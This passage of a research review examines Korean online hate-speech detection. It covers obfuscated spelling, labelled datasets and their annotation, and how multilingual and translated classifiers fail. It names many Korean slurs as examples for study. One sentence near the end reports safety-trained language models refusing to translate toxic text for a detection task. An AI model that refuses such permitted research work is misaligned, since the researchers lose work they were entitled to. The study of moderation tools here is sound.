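Some of these figures are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. Lee and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported the spread. The TextDetox classifier's drop of 22.48 points before fine-tuning has a spread of ±22.21, so the size of that loss is very uncertain. The score of 95.06 has a reported spread of ±47.56, which is impossible, because three scores with that average and a maximum of 100 can have a spread of at most about 9. Counting a stray zero as a fourth run would give almost exactly the printed number, so this is probably a calculation error. The results after fine-tuning on altered text varied by only ±0.22 and ±0.11. The other two classifiers also lost 11 and 22 points on altered spelling after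 fine-tuning on ordinary Korean, so respelling clearly does harm.

Part of the improvement may also come from extra data, since the altered training set had 5,505 pairs, three times as many as the ordinary one. Lee and colleagues also trained HateBERT on each difficulty level separately, so sets of the same size can be compared. On altered text, HateBERT scored 65.88 after training on ordinary spelling, about 69 after training on any one level of altered spelling, and 71.65 after training on all three. About half of its gain therefore came from seeing altered spelling at all, and the rest from seeing more of it. The TextDetox classifier's much larger gain is unlikely to come mostly from extra data, but the level-by-level comparison covers only HateBERT.

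### Which alterations cause most errors

Lee and colleagues found that HateBERT, after fine-tuning on altered text, misclassified 27 percent of sentences with altered sounds, 29 percent of those with altered shapes, and 29 percent of those with mixed scripts. It misclassified 35 percent of sentences with changed order and spacing and 36 percent of those with added symbols. The researchers conclude that models handle respelling by sound better than changes to a sentence's structure.

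The evidence for that ranking is thin. Every sentence had two to four alterations, often from different categories, so when the classifier mislabeled a sentence with added hearts, the hearts may not have been the cause. HateBERT was also originally an English model. A classifier pretrained on Korean would split the text into different tokens and might make errors on different alterations.

### Recovering the original text

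Native speakers recovered the original sentences far better than the language models did. Three of them rewrote 500 altered samples in standard Korean, and Lee and colleagues compared their versions with the originals using chrF, which measures how much two texts overlap in short character sequences on a scale of 0 to 100. The native speakers averaged 82.13, while Qwen2.5, an Alibaba language model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task, scored 36.32.

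This comparison exaggerates the gap between people and AI in general, because Qwen2.5 is a small model by current standards. GPT-4.1 scored 52.62 with five examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. The human score may also be higher than an average Korean's would be, because the five people listed as validators in KOTOX had all used online communities for at least six years.

The fine-tuned model nearly always produced fluent standard Korean, and altered characters remained in only about 1 percent of its outputs. But when it could not recover a word, it made something up. In one case, it turned 씨푸드, the English word "seafood" written in Hangul in the altered text, into "beef". If comments were cleaned up this way before classification, the classifier would have no sign of such errors.

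Some alterations that made text hard to classify were easy to undo. Added symbols, for instance, caused HateBERT's highest error rate, but Qwen2.5 removed them almost perfectly. A simple cleaning step might therefore help with symbols even if it is unreliable for scrambled words.

Lee and colleagues also asked the models to recover the original toxic sentences and make them polite in one step. When the models failed, they usually recovered the sentence but did not make it polite. About 80 percent of the fine-tuned model's outputs were closer to the toxic original than to the neutral target.

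### Real reviews and real comments

Lee and colleagues collected 144 reviews from sites such as Agoda and Google Maps to check their results on text that people had altered themselves. Fine-tuning on KOTOX raised Qwen2.5's chrF score on these reviews from 11.36 to 21.99, and two Korean-focused models improved more. All three scored lower on the reviews than on KOTOX.

Lee and colleagues conclude that KOTOX captures how people write in Korean online communities, but 144 travel reviews can't support so broad a conclusion. The models had to recover the reviews' original text, not judge whether it was toxic, so the test provides no evidence about detection. KOTOX was also most likely to resemble this kind of text. Many of the phrases that illustrate its rules are about hosts, dirty toilets and small rooms, which suggests that the rules are based heavily on travel reviews. A guest who wants other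 Koreans to understand a complaint that the host can't read has good reason to alter most of the sentence, whereas a forum user who wants to get one swear word past a filter needs to alter only that word.

A separate problem is that a language model wrote the toxic sentences, while the neutral ones came from a collection of informal social media text. A classifier could partly learn to tell the two sources apart by style, which would inflate its score on ordinary spelling. Altering the text would then hide the style as well as the insults, so the measured drop in its score would be too large.

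Yu, Choi and Kim (2024), in *Don't be a Fool*, avoided that problem by using human-written comments from two Korean datasets, KOLD and K-HATERS. They fine-tuned several models on the comments, then automatically altered 30, 60 or 90 percent of the words in the test sentences. Three of the models had the following macro F1 scores.

| Pretraining text | Unaltered | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
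| Cleaned Korean text | 78.64 | 75.19 | 67.96 | 62.44 |
| Many languages (XLM-R) | 72.38 | 67.87 | 60.87 | 55.78 |
| Korean online comments | 79.64 | 77.17 | 71.33 | 66.96 |

The multilingual model started lowest and lost the most, almost 17 points at the highest rate. The TextDetox classifier lost 41 points after fine-tuning on ordinary Korean, but the models and alterations differ too much to tell why its loss was larger. At 30 percent, the multilingual model lost only 4.5 points. The typical loss may be closer to 4.5 points if forum users alter only a word or two, but it could be greater if the altered word is the only offensive one.

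Respelling can disrupt a classifier's input. In one example, an insulting phrase took three tokens in ordinary spelling and as many as six when respelled. In two of the respelled versions, the tokenizer replaced the main insult with a placeholder for unknown text, so the classifier received none of the word.

The model pretrained on online comments held up best, probably because its training data already contained plenty of careless and playful spelling. Yu and colleagues got close to its results without using any such text. They added the first layer's summary vector, which stays closer to the individual tokens, to the last layer's, which a classifier normally relies on. With 90 percent of the words altered, this raised the score of the model pretrained on cleaned Korean from 62.44 to 65.49, still nearly 14 points below its score on unaltered text.

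## What Korean training data contain and who labelled them

A classifier can learn a coded insult from labelled comments only if some of the comments contain it and the people who labelled them recognised it. Korean researchers have published several large sets of labelled comments since 2020. Most of the text comes from comments on news articles, and the researchers say little about whether their annotators knew any forum slang.

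### Eight public datasets

*BEEP! Korean Corpus of Online News Comments for Toxic Speech Detection* (Moon, Cho and Lee, 2020) was one of the first sets, with about 9,400 comments on entertainment news. Its annotators followed the guideline that Cho and Moon describe. *K-MHaS* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2022) contains a much larger sample of labelled news comments, and *KOLD* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2022) combines news comments with comments on YouTube videos. The largest set, *K-HATERS* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023), contains 192,158 labelled news comments, including 8,367 BEEP! comments with new labels.

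Forum text is scarcer. Kang and colleagues mixed news comments with posts from DC Inside, Ilbe, Womad and the liberal forum Today Humor. *Why do I feel offended?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023, a different team from the one behind K-HATERS) introduces the KODOLI dataset, built from DC Inside and Naver comments. *KoMultiText* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2023) takes all its text from one DC Inside board, the "Real-time Best Gallery".

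UnSmile and the comment dataset from Kang and colleagues are probably versions of one collection. Kang and colleagues link to UnSmile's download page when they describe their comments, and *From Ground Trust to Truth* cites their paper as UnSmile's source. *Open Korean Corpora* (2020), a survey that now also covers later datasets, lists UnSmile as 19,000 texts.

Most of the papers measure annotator agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. K-MHaS uses Cohen's kappa, which is calculated differently, but 0 and 1 have the same meanings.

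| Dataset | Source and dates | Size | Labels | Agreement | Forum text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEEP! | entertainment news, Jan 2018–Feb 2020 | about 9,400 | bias (gender, other, none); toxicity (hate, offensive, none) | alpha 0.49 and 0.50 | no |
| K-MHaS | news, Jan 2018–June 2020 | 109,692 | hate speech or not; eight categories, several allowed | kappa 0.89 | no |
| Kang and colleagues | news articles, Jan 2019–June 2020; four forums, undated | 24,000 | seven kinds of hate speech, other hate, profanity, harmless | alpha 0.71 | part |
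| UnSmile | probably as above | 19,000 | hate speech, offensive, clean | probably as above | part |
| KODOLI | DC Inside, Oct–Dec 2020; Naver news, July–Sept 2021; some product reviews | about 38,000 | offensive, likely offensive, not offensive; abusive words; sentiment | alpha 0.42 for offensiveness, 0.72 for abusive words | part |
| KOLD | Naver news and YouTube, Mar 2020–Mar 2022 | 40,429 | offensive or not; type of target; target group | alpha 0.55 | no |
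| K-HATERS | Naver news, mostly July–Aug 2021 | 192,158 | 13 ratings of target and type of abuse | none reported | no |
| KoMultiText | DC Inside, undated | about 40,000 labelled | attitude, profanity, nine kinds of bias | none reported | all |

If UnSmile is a version of the Kang set and the repeated BEEP! comments count once, these datasets hold about 445,000 labelled comments. Forum text would make up less than a quarter of that total even if every comment in the Kang set and KODOLI came from a forum.

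The data are also old. *From Ground Trust to Truth* found that the most recent dataset in common use ended in March 2022. KoMultiText could be slightly newer, since its paper appeared in 2023. South Koreans elected Yoon Suk Yeol in March 2022, so insults from that election, such as *ijjik*, are unlikely to appear often in these datasets, if at all.

Some slang is common in news comments as well as on forums. *Teul* (틀), the first syllable block of "denture", is the most frequent keyword in K-MHaS's age category, with 1,918 uses, or about 17 per 1,000 comments in the whole dataset. In KoMultiText it appears about 14 times per 1,000 comments. Other slang is mainly forum vocabulary. *Hannam* appears 320 times among KoMultiText's gender keywords, or about 8 times per 1,000 comments. It is not among the top five gender keywords in K-MHaS, where the fifth has 134 uses, so it appears there at most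 about 1.2 times per 1,000 comments. The two teams may have split words differently, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it.

KoMultiText's annotators also recognised some of the harder coded insults. The dataset's most frequent keywords for regional bias include *hongeo* ("skate"), with 231 uses, and *tonggui* ("whole roast"), with 92.

### Which comments get in

Researchers rarely label a random sample, because most comments are harmless and annotators cost money. The methods they use instead to find abusive comments can miss the slang.

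BEEP! started with 10.4 million comments under 23,700 articles, sampled two articles a day and took the twenty comments with the highest downvote scores from each. Readers downvote what they recognise as abusive, so an insult that most of them missed was unlikely to be selected. K-MHaS chose comments at random but discarded any shorter than ten characters, because these were often one word. A forum insult can be a single word, such as *kkabojeon* (까보전), the three-syllable taunt about a wrongdoer from Jeolla, and the length rule would have removed any comment containing only that word.

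Gaps in one dataset can carry over to the next. K-HATERS selected half of its new comments at random and the other half with a classifier trained on BEEP!. If an insult was missing from BEEP!'s celebrity news comments, that classifier had no basis for selecting comments that contained it, unless they also contained other abuse.

To stop particular topics from dominating, KODOLI counted the words that appeared often in each topic and replaced some of the comments containing them with comments from elsewhere. This is sensible for a celebrity's name, but it probably reduced the amount of slang, because a gallery's favourite insult also appears unusually often in one place.

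KoMultiText comes closest to what a moderator would see, because Choi and colleagues collected its 150,000 comments in sequence, without picking out abusive ones, and then labelled about 40,000 of them. However, they balanced the 2,000-comment test set, so rarer kinds of bias appear much more often there than on the board.

### How KOLD works

KOLD gives the most detailed account of how researchers build a labelled Korean dataset. Jeong and colleagues searched Naver and YouTube for articles and videos using 26 keywords likely to lead to abusive comments, including "feminism", "queer", "refugee", "Korean-Chinese", "Islam" and "church". The comments underneath did not have to contain a keyword, so the dataset could include unfamiliar insults that a search for a fixed list of insults would miss. None of the keywords concerned Honam, Yeongnam or a political party.

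Annotators then answered up to three questions about each comment.

- Level A: is it offensive? Swearing without a target counts, as do insults, threats and sarcasm.
- Level B: if so, does it target an individual, a group, something else such as a company, or nobody?
- Level C: if it targets a group, which one? The researchers drew up a list of 21, including women, men, feminists, Chinese people and Korean-Chinese people.

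The annotators also highlighted the words that made the comment offensive and the words that named its target. Under a video about marrying a Korean-Chinese person, for example, one commenter wished that all *Joseonjok* would go back to China. The labels are "offensive", "group" and "Korean-Chinese", and *Joseonjok* is the highlighted target.

Just over half of the 40,429 comments are offensive. Of the offensive comments, 12,413 target a group, 3,899 an individual and 1,402 something else, while 2,596 have no target. The group-targeted comments, which correspond roughly to hate speech, make up 30.7 percent of the dataset. That proportion is a poor estimate for Naver or YouTube as a whole, because the researchers sought out contentious topics.

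Three people labelled each comment, and the majority decided. The 3,124 annotators had to pass a qualification test, and none could label more than 1 percent of the data. The researchers removed anyone who got hidden check questions wrong. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.55 for whether a comment was offensive, 0.45 for the type of target and 0.65 for the group, an average of 0.55. These are middling scores: annotators agreed far more often than chance but still disagreed about many comments after training and screening.

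### Who the targets are

Jeong and colleagues compared the groups attacked in KOLD with those in HateXplain, an English dataset from 2021. The percentages are shares of all group labels.

| Rank | KOLD | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feminists, 11.4 | Africans, 21.6 |
| 2 | LGBTQ+ people, 10.6 | Jews, 13.0 |
| 3 | Women, 8.7 | Muslims, 12.4 |
| 4 | Muslims, 8.2 | Gay people, 10.2 |
| 5 | Progressives, 8.1 | Women, 9.5 |
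| 6 | Men, 4.6 | Arabs, 6.2 |
| 7 | Christians, 4.0 | Refugees, 3.5 |
| 8 | Chinese people, 3.7 | White people, 3.1 |
| 9 | Korean-Chinese people, 3.5 | Hispanic people, 2.7 |
| 10 | Conservatives, 2.4 | Men, 2.1 |

HateXplain contains many attacks on Africans and Jews, who are not among the ten most common targets in KOLD, but few if any on feminists or Korean-Chinese people. English datasets also tend to put all Asians in one category, which is of little use in South Korea, where most of the people writing the abuse are Asian too. Jeong and colleagues concluded that each language needs data suited to its own culture. A classifier trained on machine-translated English comments did much worse on KOLD than one trained on KOLD itself.

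The ranking is weaker evidence of how often Koreans attack each group. Five of the 26 keywords concern gender and feminism, and others include "Islam" and "Taliban", so feminists and Muslims were bound to rank highly. By contrast, K-HATERS sampled society, politics and world news without topic keywords, and its annotators found abuse about politics in roughly 34,700 comments and abuse about gender in only roughly 4,200.

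### Titles and missing targets

In 55.1 percent of KOLD's group-targeted comments, the annotators highlighted no words that named the target. Korean speakers routinely leave out a subject that is clear from the context. Under a news article titled "'Islam' in Korea", one commenter wrote that their beliefs didn't matter and that the frightening thing was that they killed people. The original Korean comment has no word for "they". Under a report that deserters had killed four Korean-Chinese people in China, another commenter called it a good murder. Jeong and colleagues trained a classifier on offensive comments alone to predict the type of target, and it wrongly predicted that this comment had none.

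To measure how much the title helps, the researchers trained the same Korean model with and without it.

| Task | F1, comment only | F1, comment and title | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or not | 76.9 | 77.2 | 0.3 |
| Type of target | 56.1 | 57.6 | 1.5 |
| Target group | 42.8 | 55.9 | 13.1 |

Seeing the article's title helped models identify the target of a comment, with a gain of 13.1, but the gain in detecting whether the comment was offensive was only 0.3, which is small enough to be chance. Part of the larger gain may come from how the researchers collected the data. They found many of the articles by searching for a group's name, so the title often contains the answer, and a model can do well by guessing that abuse under an article about Islam targets Muslims. A forum thread may have a joke or a picture at the top instead.

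Context may still matter for coded insults, despite the small gain on offensiveness. For example, whether a remark about the smell of skate is a slur can depend on the article above it. KOLD's keywords made such comments rare, and an average over thousands of ordinary insults would hide any improvement on the few that depend on the title.

### When annotators do not know the word

No Korean study has measured how often annotators miss forum slang, but a simple calculation shows how a majority vote could mislabel it. If three in ten annotators know an insult and the others take it for a harmless word, the chance that at least two of three annotators know it is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. The majority vote would therefore label the comment "not offensive" almost four times in five. Training on that label is worse than leaving the comment out, because the classifier learns that the insult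 is harmless.

A high agreement score would not reveal the error, because if none of the three annotators knows the word, they agree perfectly. K-MHaS has the highest kappa in the table, 0.89, but its five annotators worked from lists of keywords for each category. The lists would have helped them agree on familiar insults such as *mamchung* and *jaeang* (재앙), "disaster", a pun on former president Moon Jae-in's given name. They did not help with unlisted insults. Annotators could mark a comment "uncertain" for all five to review, but only if they noticed something odd about it.

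Kang and colleagues relied instead on expert annotators. All 13, including the authors, had at least a master's degree in a social science. One comment they labelled as regional hate speech is a list of places, "Daerim, Ansan, Bucheon, Incheon, Shinan", followed by a laugh and a remark that everyone will know them. The comment looks harmless if read literally, but most of the places are areas where many foreign workers live.

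Even correct labels can mislead a classifier. *Hongeo* (skate, the fish) was nearly always a slur in the comments Kang and colleagues used, so their first classifier flagged sentences that mentioned skate in any context. It also gave "that person is Chinese" a score of 0.867 for racial hate. The researchers then added about 11,000 sentences to the training data, most of them neutral, including text from Wikipedia articles on dentures and *gwamegi*. The score for "that person is Chinese" fell to 0.196.

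### Insults without swearing, and swearing without insult

KODOLI has a separate class, "likely offensive", for sarcasm, jokes based on stereotypes, and swearing without malice. Eleven annotators agreed less on whether a comment was offensive (alpha = 0.42) than on whether it contained abusive words (alpha = 0.72).

They had good reason to disagree, because forum users often swear in approval. *Jonna jalhanda* (존나 잘한다), for instance, means roughly "damn good". Other comments discuss an insult rather than use it. KODOLI's best classifier wrongly flagged one whose writer said a vulgar word did not sound very harsh to them. About a fifth of the comments with abusive language, 2,513 of 12,510, are in the "not offensive" class.

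That classifier did badly on the middle category, likely offensive comments. With no extra training tasks, its F1 score was 40.7 on these, compared with 90.8 on harmless comments and 76.8 on offensive ones. The researchers examined 718 likely offensive comments and found that the classifier had labelled 208 harmless and 197 offensive. Most of the 208 contained no abusive words and most of the 197 did, so the classifier was largely reacting to swearing. Coded insults contain no swear words, so it would tend to label them harmless.

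The true difficulty is probably greater, because KODOLI leaves out any comment for which no label received more than half of the votes. A comment with five votes for "offensive", four for "likely offensive" and two for "not offensive" would be left out, although nine of the eleven annotators thought it was at least likely to be offensive. A word that only some annotators recognised would often produce a split like this. The paper acknowledges that its data may not cover new words well.

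### One comment, several correct labels

Some disagreement comes from labelling rules rather than knowledge. Cho and Moon deliberately included insults aimed at men, as did Kang and colleagues. KODOLI's rule is less consistent. Its definition of hate speech covers hostility to groups that have historically suffered discrimination, which would normally exclude men. Yet the paper's examples include a comment about seeing a *hannam* with a white woman in McDonald's.

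KOLD and K-HATERS each include a comment that calls feminism a mental illness, but they label attacks on feminists differently. In KOLD, Jeong and colleagues put feminists under "miscellaneous", reasoning that they share an ideology rather than a gender. The K-HATERS annotators rated their comment as severe abuse about gender and mild abuse about disability. Both choices are defensible, but a classifier trained on the two datasets together would get contradictory labels for similar comments.

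Almost every scheme classifies a slur against people from Honam differently. Kang and colleagues and KoMultiText have a category for region. K-MHaS puts the slur under "origin", where the most frequent keyword is *jjangkkae*, the slur for Chinese people. K-HATERS also combines region with race, BEEP! has only "other bias" for it, and KODOLI does not record targets. KOLD has no regional group, so the slur would have to go under "others". Only the first two schemes therefore let researchers measure separately how well a classifier detects regional insults.

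Labelling political comments requires deciding how much rudeness is acceptable. In KOLD, a comment declaring the conservative politician Lee Jun-seok "OUT" over an anti-discrimination law is labelled offensive. *From Ground Trust to Truth* treats a call for President Yoon to step down as acceptable criticism.

K-HATERS tested how much these differences matter. Its annotators relabelled the BEEP! comments and moved many from "hate" to "offensive", because BEEP!'s "hate" class includes severe insults to individuals. K-HATERS also trained the same model on equal-sized samples from three older datasets and tested each version on K-HATERS comments. Macro F1 was 63.1 after training on KOLD, 52.8 after BEEP! and 46.1 after K-MHaS. The model trained on K-MHaS often labelled offensive comments as normal. The 17-point gap between KOLD and K-MHaS reflects differences in definitions as well as in the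 comments, so it does not show that K-MHaS has the worst labels.

### Careful and careless annotators

K-HATERS also tested whether some people were worse at labelling than others. All 405 annotators took a Korean version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of six short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

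The researchers trained one model on comments labelled by people who got every puzzle wrong, and another on an equal number labelled by everyone else. The first model was less accurate, and its error rates varied more between target groups. The researchers suggest that low scorers paid less attention to the labelling. Each comment apparently had only one annotator, since the researchers could sort comments by the labeller's score. If so, no majority vote could correct a careless label.

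The test does not measure knowledge of slang, however, so a careful annotator can solve all six puzzles without knowing what *kkabojeon* means. The researchers advise against using the test to choose annotators because it could unfairly exclude some groups. They suggest using it in a pilot to find people who are not paying attention or have misunderstood the guideline.

The annotators' age and gender might also have affected the labels. Of the 405 annotators, 309 were women, 338 were in their twenties or thirties, and only 11 were 50 or older. They may well have recognised *teulttak* more readily than older Koreans would, and may have judged *hannam* or *mamchung* differently from a group with more men. The researchers did not compare labels by gender or age, so the size of any effect is unknown.

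## What happens when a classifier from another language reads Korean slang

A classifier trained without Korean toxicity labels, such as Unitary's or TextDetox's, scores a Korean forum comment based on what it learned from labelled comments in other languages and from Korean text in pretraining.

### One comment about home shopping

Jeon and colleagues illustrate their K/DA dataset with two versions of a comment about home shopping. The neutral version is ㅋㅋ 홈쇼핑은 어른들 애용하는 쇼핑몰, roughly "lol, home shopping is the older folks' favourite mall". The offensive version replaces 어른들 (*eoreundeul*), "grown-ups" or "elders", with 틀딱들이 (*teulttakdeuri*), *teulttak* with a plural ending and a subject particle. Only that word changes, so any difference in a classifier's score comes from it.

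The software might cut the two comments into tokens like this.

| Version | Possible tokens |
|---|---|
| Neutral | ㅋㅋ / 홈쇼핑 / 은 / 어른 / 들 / 애용 / 하는 / 쇼핑몰 |
| With the slur | ㅋㅋ / 홈쇼핑 / 은 / 틀 / 딱 / 들이 / 애용 / 하는 / 쇼핑몰 |

The tokenizer keeps the word for "elder" whole but splits the slur into two pieces that are harmless on their own. The surrounding words are all about shopping, so they add no sign of hostility. Unless the two pieces often appeared together as an insult in the pretraining text, the vector that summarises the comment will be much like that of any other remark about shopping.

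Suppose *w*·*h* + *b*, which the last layer converts into a score, is −3.2 for the neutral version and −1.4 for the offensive one. The scores are then about 0.04 and 0.20. The slur raises the score about fivefold, but the comment still passes at a threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.15 would catch it, along with many harmless comments.

The token split and the scores are illustrative. Jeon and colleagues do not report any classifier's score for this pair.

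### Why the slur adds so little

The lack of Korean labels is probably the biggest cause, because the last layer learns which vectors count as toxic only from labelled comments. A Korean obscenity with a close English equivalent may have a vector near those of English obscenities, so the classifier can recognise it without Korean labels, but *teulttak* has no such equivalent. In the KOTOX tests, training on labelled Korean sentences greatly improved the TextDetox classifier's performance on text in ordinary spelling.

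Multilingual models have few Korean tokens, which can make Korean slang harder for them to classify. Multilingual BERT, an early example, has about 119,000 vocabulary entries for 104 languages, while KoELECTRA, a Korean model, has 35,000 for Korean alone. *KORMo* (2025), a report on an open Korean language model, found very few Korean tokens in the vocabularies of English-centred models such as LLaMA. It also found harmful words among the tokens of several Korean-focused models and described this as a safety problem. These tokens could help moderation, though, because a slur with its own token also has its own vector. A classifier can sometimes recognise a slur even when it is split into pieces. For example, the single syllable block 틀 is so common as an insult in K-MHaS that a model trained on those comments can learn its hostile sense.

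Some hostile meanings may be missing from the pretraining text. A model can represent the fish *hongeo* very well even if that text never uses the word as a regional slur. More Korean text would help only if it included people using the word that way, and an encyclopedia contains little of that.

English training data also leave out many targets of Korean insults. This hardly affects the home-shopping comment, because people insult the old in English too, but it matters more for comments about *Joseonjok*, feminists and people from Honam, whom English datasets seldom or never include as targets. The information that makes a comment hostile may also be outside the comment, as with the baseball players' chant about Starbucks. A classifier that receives only the comment cannot use that information, however it was trained.

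### False alarms

A classifier without Korean labels should make some kinds of false alarm less often than a Korean one. A multilingual classifier that has never learned the skate slur should not flag a restaurant review just because it mentions the fish, as Kang and colleagues' first classifier might have done. The same probably applies to the dialect ending *-no*, which only a classifier trained on Korean forum text could learn to associate with Ilbe.

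Identity words are a bigger risk. Hateful comments name their targets, so a classifier can learn to associate group names with abuse. A multilingual classifier may transfer this association from English to the Korean words for Muslims or Black people, while missing the slurs that Koreans invented.

Training on Korean data can produce the same bias. Lee and colleagues explain that under the K-MHaS labelling rule, the word "women" does not by itself make a comment hateful. But the two most frequent keywords in the dataset's gender category are the everyday words for "woman" (여자, 1,704 uses) and "man" (남자, 990). The list does not include how often these words appear in harmless comments, so it cannot be used to judge how strong the resulting bias would be.

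Labels can also teach a classifier to treat a person's name as a sign of abuse. Jeon and colleagues point to a comment in KODOLI, "the meaning of Roh Moo-hyun's name", that is labelled "abuse". The annotators may have had good reason to suspect mockery, since part of the dataset comes from DC Inside. Still, a classifier trained on such examples could flag a pupil's question about the former president. The same dataset labels a comment expressing a wish to blow up China "not offensive".

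Quoted insults cause classifier errors in any language. When a mother reports that a stranger called her a *mamchung*, a classifier trained without Korean labels may correctly mark her post as non-toxic, but only because it recognizes neither the insult nor the quotation.

### Korean comments translated into English and Arabic

The most detailed test of classifiers across cultures is Lee, Jung and Oh's *Hate Speech Classifiers are Culturally Insensitive* (2023). They built three classifiers, each pretrained and fine-tuned in one language. The Korean one was trained on KOLD's news and YouTube comments, the English one on the SBIC dataset, and the Arabic one on Arabic tweets. They then used Google's translation service to translate each test set into the other two languages, so the English classifier, for example, scored Korean comments in English translation.

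To remove bad translations, the researchers translated every text back into its original language and measured how close the result was to the original. They kept a text only if it scored at least 0.7 for both languages. This left 3,671 of KOLD's 4,045 test comments. Of those that remained, 31.8 percent were hate speech.

| Test comments | Classifier | F1 | Harmless comments flagged | Hate speech missed |
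|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, original | Korean | 81 | 8% | 32% |
| Korean, translated into English | English | 59 | 4% | 76% |
| Korean, translated into Arabic | Arabic | 49 | 2% | 91% |
| English, original | English | 87 | 9% | 18% |
| English, translated into Korean | Korean | 56 | 5% | 77% |

The F1 scores make the translated results look better than they are. The scores match the error rates only if they are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hate speech and for everything else. For hate speech alone, the F1 score would be about 73 for the Korean classifier and 36 for the English one. A program that flagged nothing would have a macro F1 of about 41, not far below the English classifier's 59.

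The classifiers raised fewer false alarms but missed more hate speech. The researchers suggest that the classifiers defaulted to the more common label, "not hate", when the content was unfamiliar, and that they had no bias against groups absent from their training data.

The errors depended strongly on the target. The English classifier missed more than 85 percent of the hate speech against Chinese people and against Korean-Chinese people, while the Korean classifier missed 18 percent and 34 percent, respectively. For hate speech against Black people, the English classifier missed 32 percent and the Korean one missed 27 percent. This is good evidence that the targets in the training data matter, although the comparison for Black people rests on only about 20 comments.

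Differing definitions of hate speech also contribute to the errors. One comment that the English classifier missed tells women who want equality to accept conscription too, and asks how they can complain of discrimination while enjoying all the benefits. Korean annotators labelled it as hate speech against a group. An English reader who does not know about the long dispute over military service might see it as a rude political argument. The classifier's answer is wrong by KOLD's label, but English-speaking annotators might not have agreed with that label.

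The problem is not limited to Korean, since each classifier did poorly on hatred from the other society. In the reverse test, the Korean classifier missed more than 95 percent of the English abuse aimed at victims of mass shootings, a target that KOLD's annotators rarely or never saw.

Lee and colleagues found no clear relationship between translation quality and F1, but this does not rule out translation as a cause of the errors. When they read a sample of the translations that passed the filter, only about 70 percent properly conveyed the original meaning. A similarity score may also stay high when a translator replaces a slur with a polite word, because the rest of the sentence is unchanged. The test comments came from news articles and videos, and the researchers did not count the forum slang in them.

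### Insults lost in translation

Developers can also translate English training data into Korean and train a Korean model on it. Jeong and colleagues tried this with OLID, the English dataset whose labelling scheme KOLD follows. They trained the same Korean model once on translated OLID and once on KOLD, and tested both versions on KOLD comments. The version trained on translations had an F1 score of 63.2 for offensive comments, against 76.9 for the version trained on KOLD.

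About half of KOLD's comments are offensive, so a program that flagged every comment would have an F1 score of about 66. The classifier trained on translated data scored slightly lower than that. It may still have ranked comments better than chance, since F1 depends on the threshold for flagging a comment.

Jeong and colleagues also tested MUDES, a multilingual model that was trained on English labels to highlight the offensive words in a comment. It scored 61.6 on English but 12.8 on KOLD, where a model trained on Korean labels scored 40.6. Part of the gap may come from the marking rules, because KOLD's annotators also highlighted offensive word endings and emojis. But even the Korean-trained model scored low, which suggests that identifying the insulting word is harder than detecting that a comment is insulting.

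K/DA contains an example of how translation can delete an insult, taken from a Korean version of CADD, an English dataset built from Reddit posts. In the original, one user says they hate racism, especially when Black people fight for their rights, and another replies that only a [racial slur] would say something like that. The translation replaces the slur with 흑인 (*heugin*), the ordinary Korean word for a Black person, so the reply becomes "only Black people would say something like that".

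The translated sentence is still prejudiced and still labeled "toxic", but it has lost its strongest sign of hostility. A classifier trained on many such sentences would learn little about slurs and might learn to treat *heugin* as a sign of toxicity. The translation error would then make the classifier both miss insults and flag harmless sentences.

Translating the home-shopping comment into English has a similar effect. Jeon and colleagues' English version turns *teulttakdeuri* into "boomers", misspelled as "bommers". That is a sensible choice because it shows readers that the word mocks older people, but "boomer" is a mild tease and loses the contempt of *teulttak*. An English classifier would probably give the translated comment a low score, which would be reasonable for the English sentence.

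### Translating before classifying

*Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025), a much broader test, found that translation can still be useful for detecting toxicity. It compared two methods in 17 languages, not including Korean. In one, a classifier scored the original comment. In the other, a translation system put the comment into English and an English-capable classifier scored the translation. People wrote and labelled all the comments.

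Translating text before classifying it worked better than classifying it directly in 13 of 16 languages when the direct classifiers were trained on a different kind of data from the test, but in only three of seven when they were trained on the same dataset as the test. The benefit was larger for languages with more text on the web and better translation systems, which is encouraging for Korean.

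The comparison is somewhat biased towards translation, because Bell and colleagues picked the best result for each language and had more translator-classifier combinations to choose from than direct classifiers. When they held the classifier constant, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

Their measure was AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, which does not depend on a threshold. In the illustrative home-shopping example, scoring the slur 0.20 and the harmless comment 0.04 would count as a success, even though a platform using a threshold of 0.5 would leave the slur up. A classifier with a high AUC can rank comments well, but the platform still has to find a suitable threshold for each language.

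The findings agree with the Korean ones more than they seem to. Lee, Jung and Oh compared translation with a Korean classifier trained and tested on KOLD, and translation usually does worse when the classifier is tested on the dataset it was trained on. A Korean classifier trained on news comments would have a smaller advantage on a DC Inside gallery, where the posts differ from its training data. But translation is also most likely to fail on a gallery's own words, so neither study shows which method would catch more slang there.

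Bell and colleagues found that language models with safety training sometimes refuse to translate toxic text. Further training on translation reduced the refusals but sometimes made toxicity detection less accurate for languages with few resources.

### What multilingual models learn from Korean labels

Multilingual models do much better once they are fine-tuned on labeled Korean text. In K-MHaS, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Multilingual BERT and four Korean models on about 79,000 news comments. Multilingual BERT had a micro F1 score of 81.4, and the Korean models scored between 84.1 and 85.0. Micro F1 pools all the categories, so common ones count for more. Multilingual BERT trailed by about three or four points, a much smaller gap than in the translation tests.

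Multilingual BERT scored 45.6 on the 177 test comments that attacked both someone's gender and their appearance, while every Korean model scored above 78. The average obscures this gap, which the researchers do not explain. The gap may matter for forum slang, since words like *seonggoe* ("plastic surgery monster") combine both kinds of attack.

Pretraining text also seems to have made a difference. KoELECTRA has about a seventh of the other models' average parameter count, yet it had the best or second-best result on five of the six measures. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its pretraining on sources that include Namuwiki, a Korean wiki with much modern slang, while the other models relied mainly on Wikipedia. The models also differ in design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the text.

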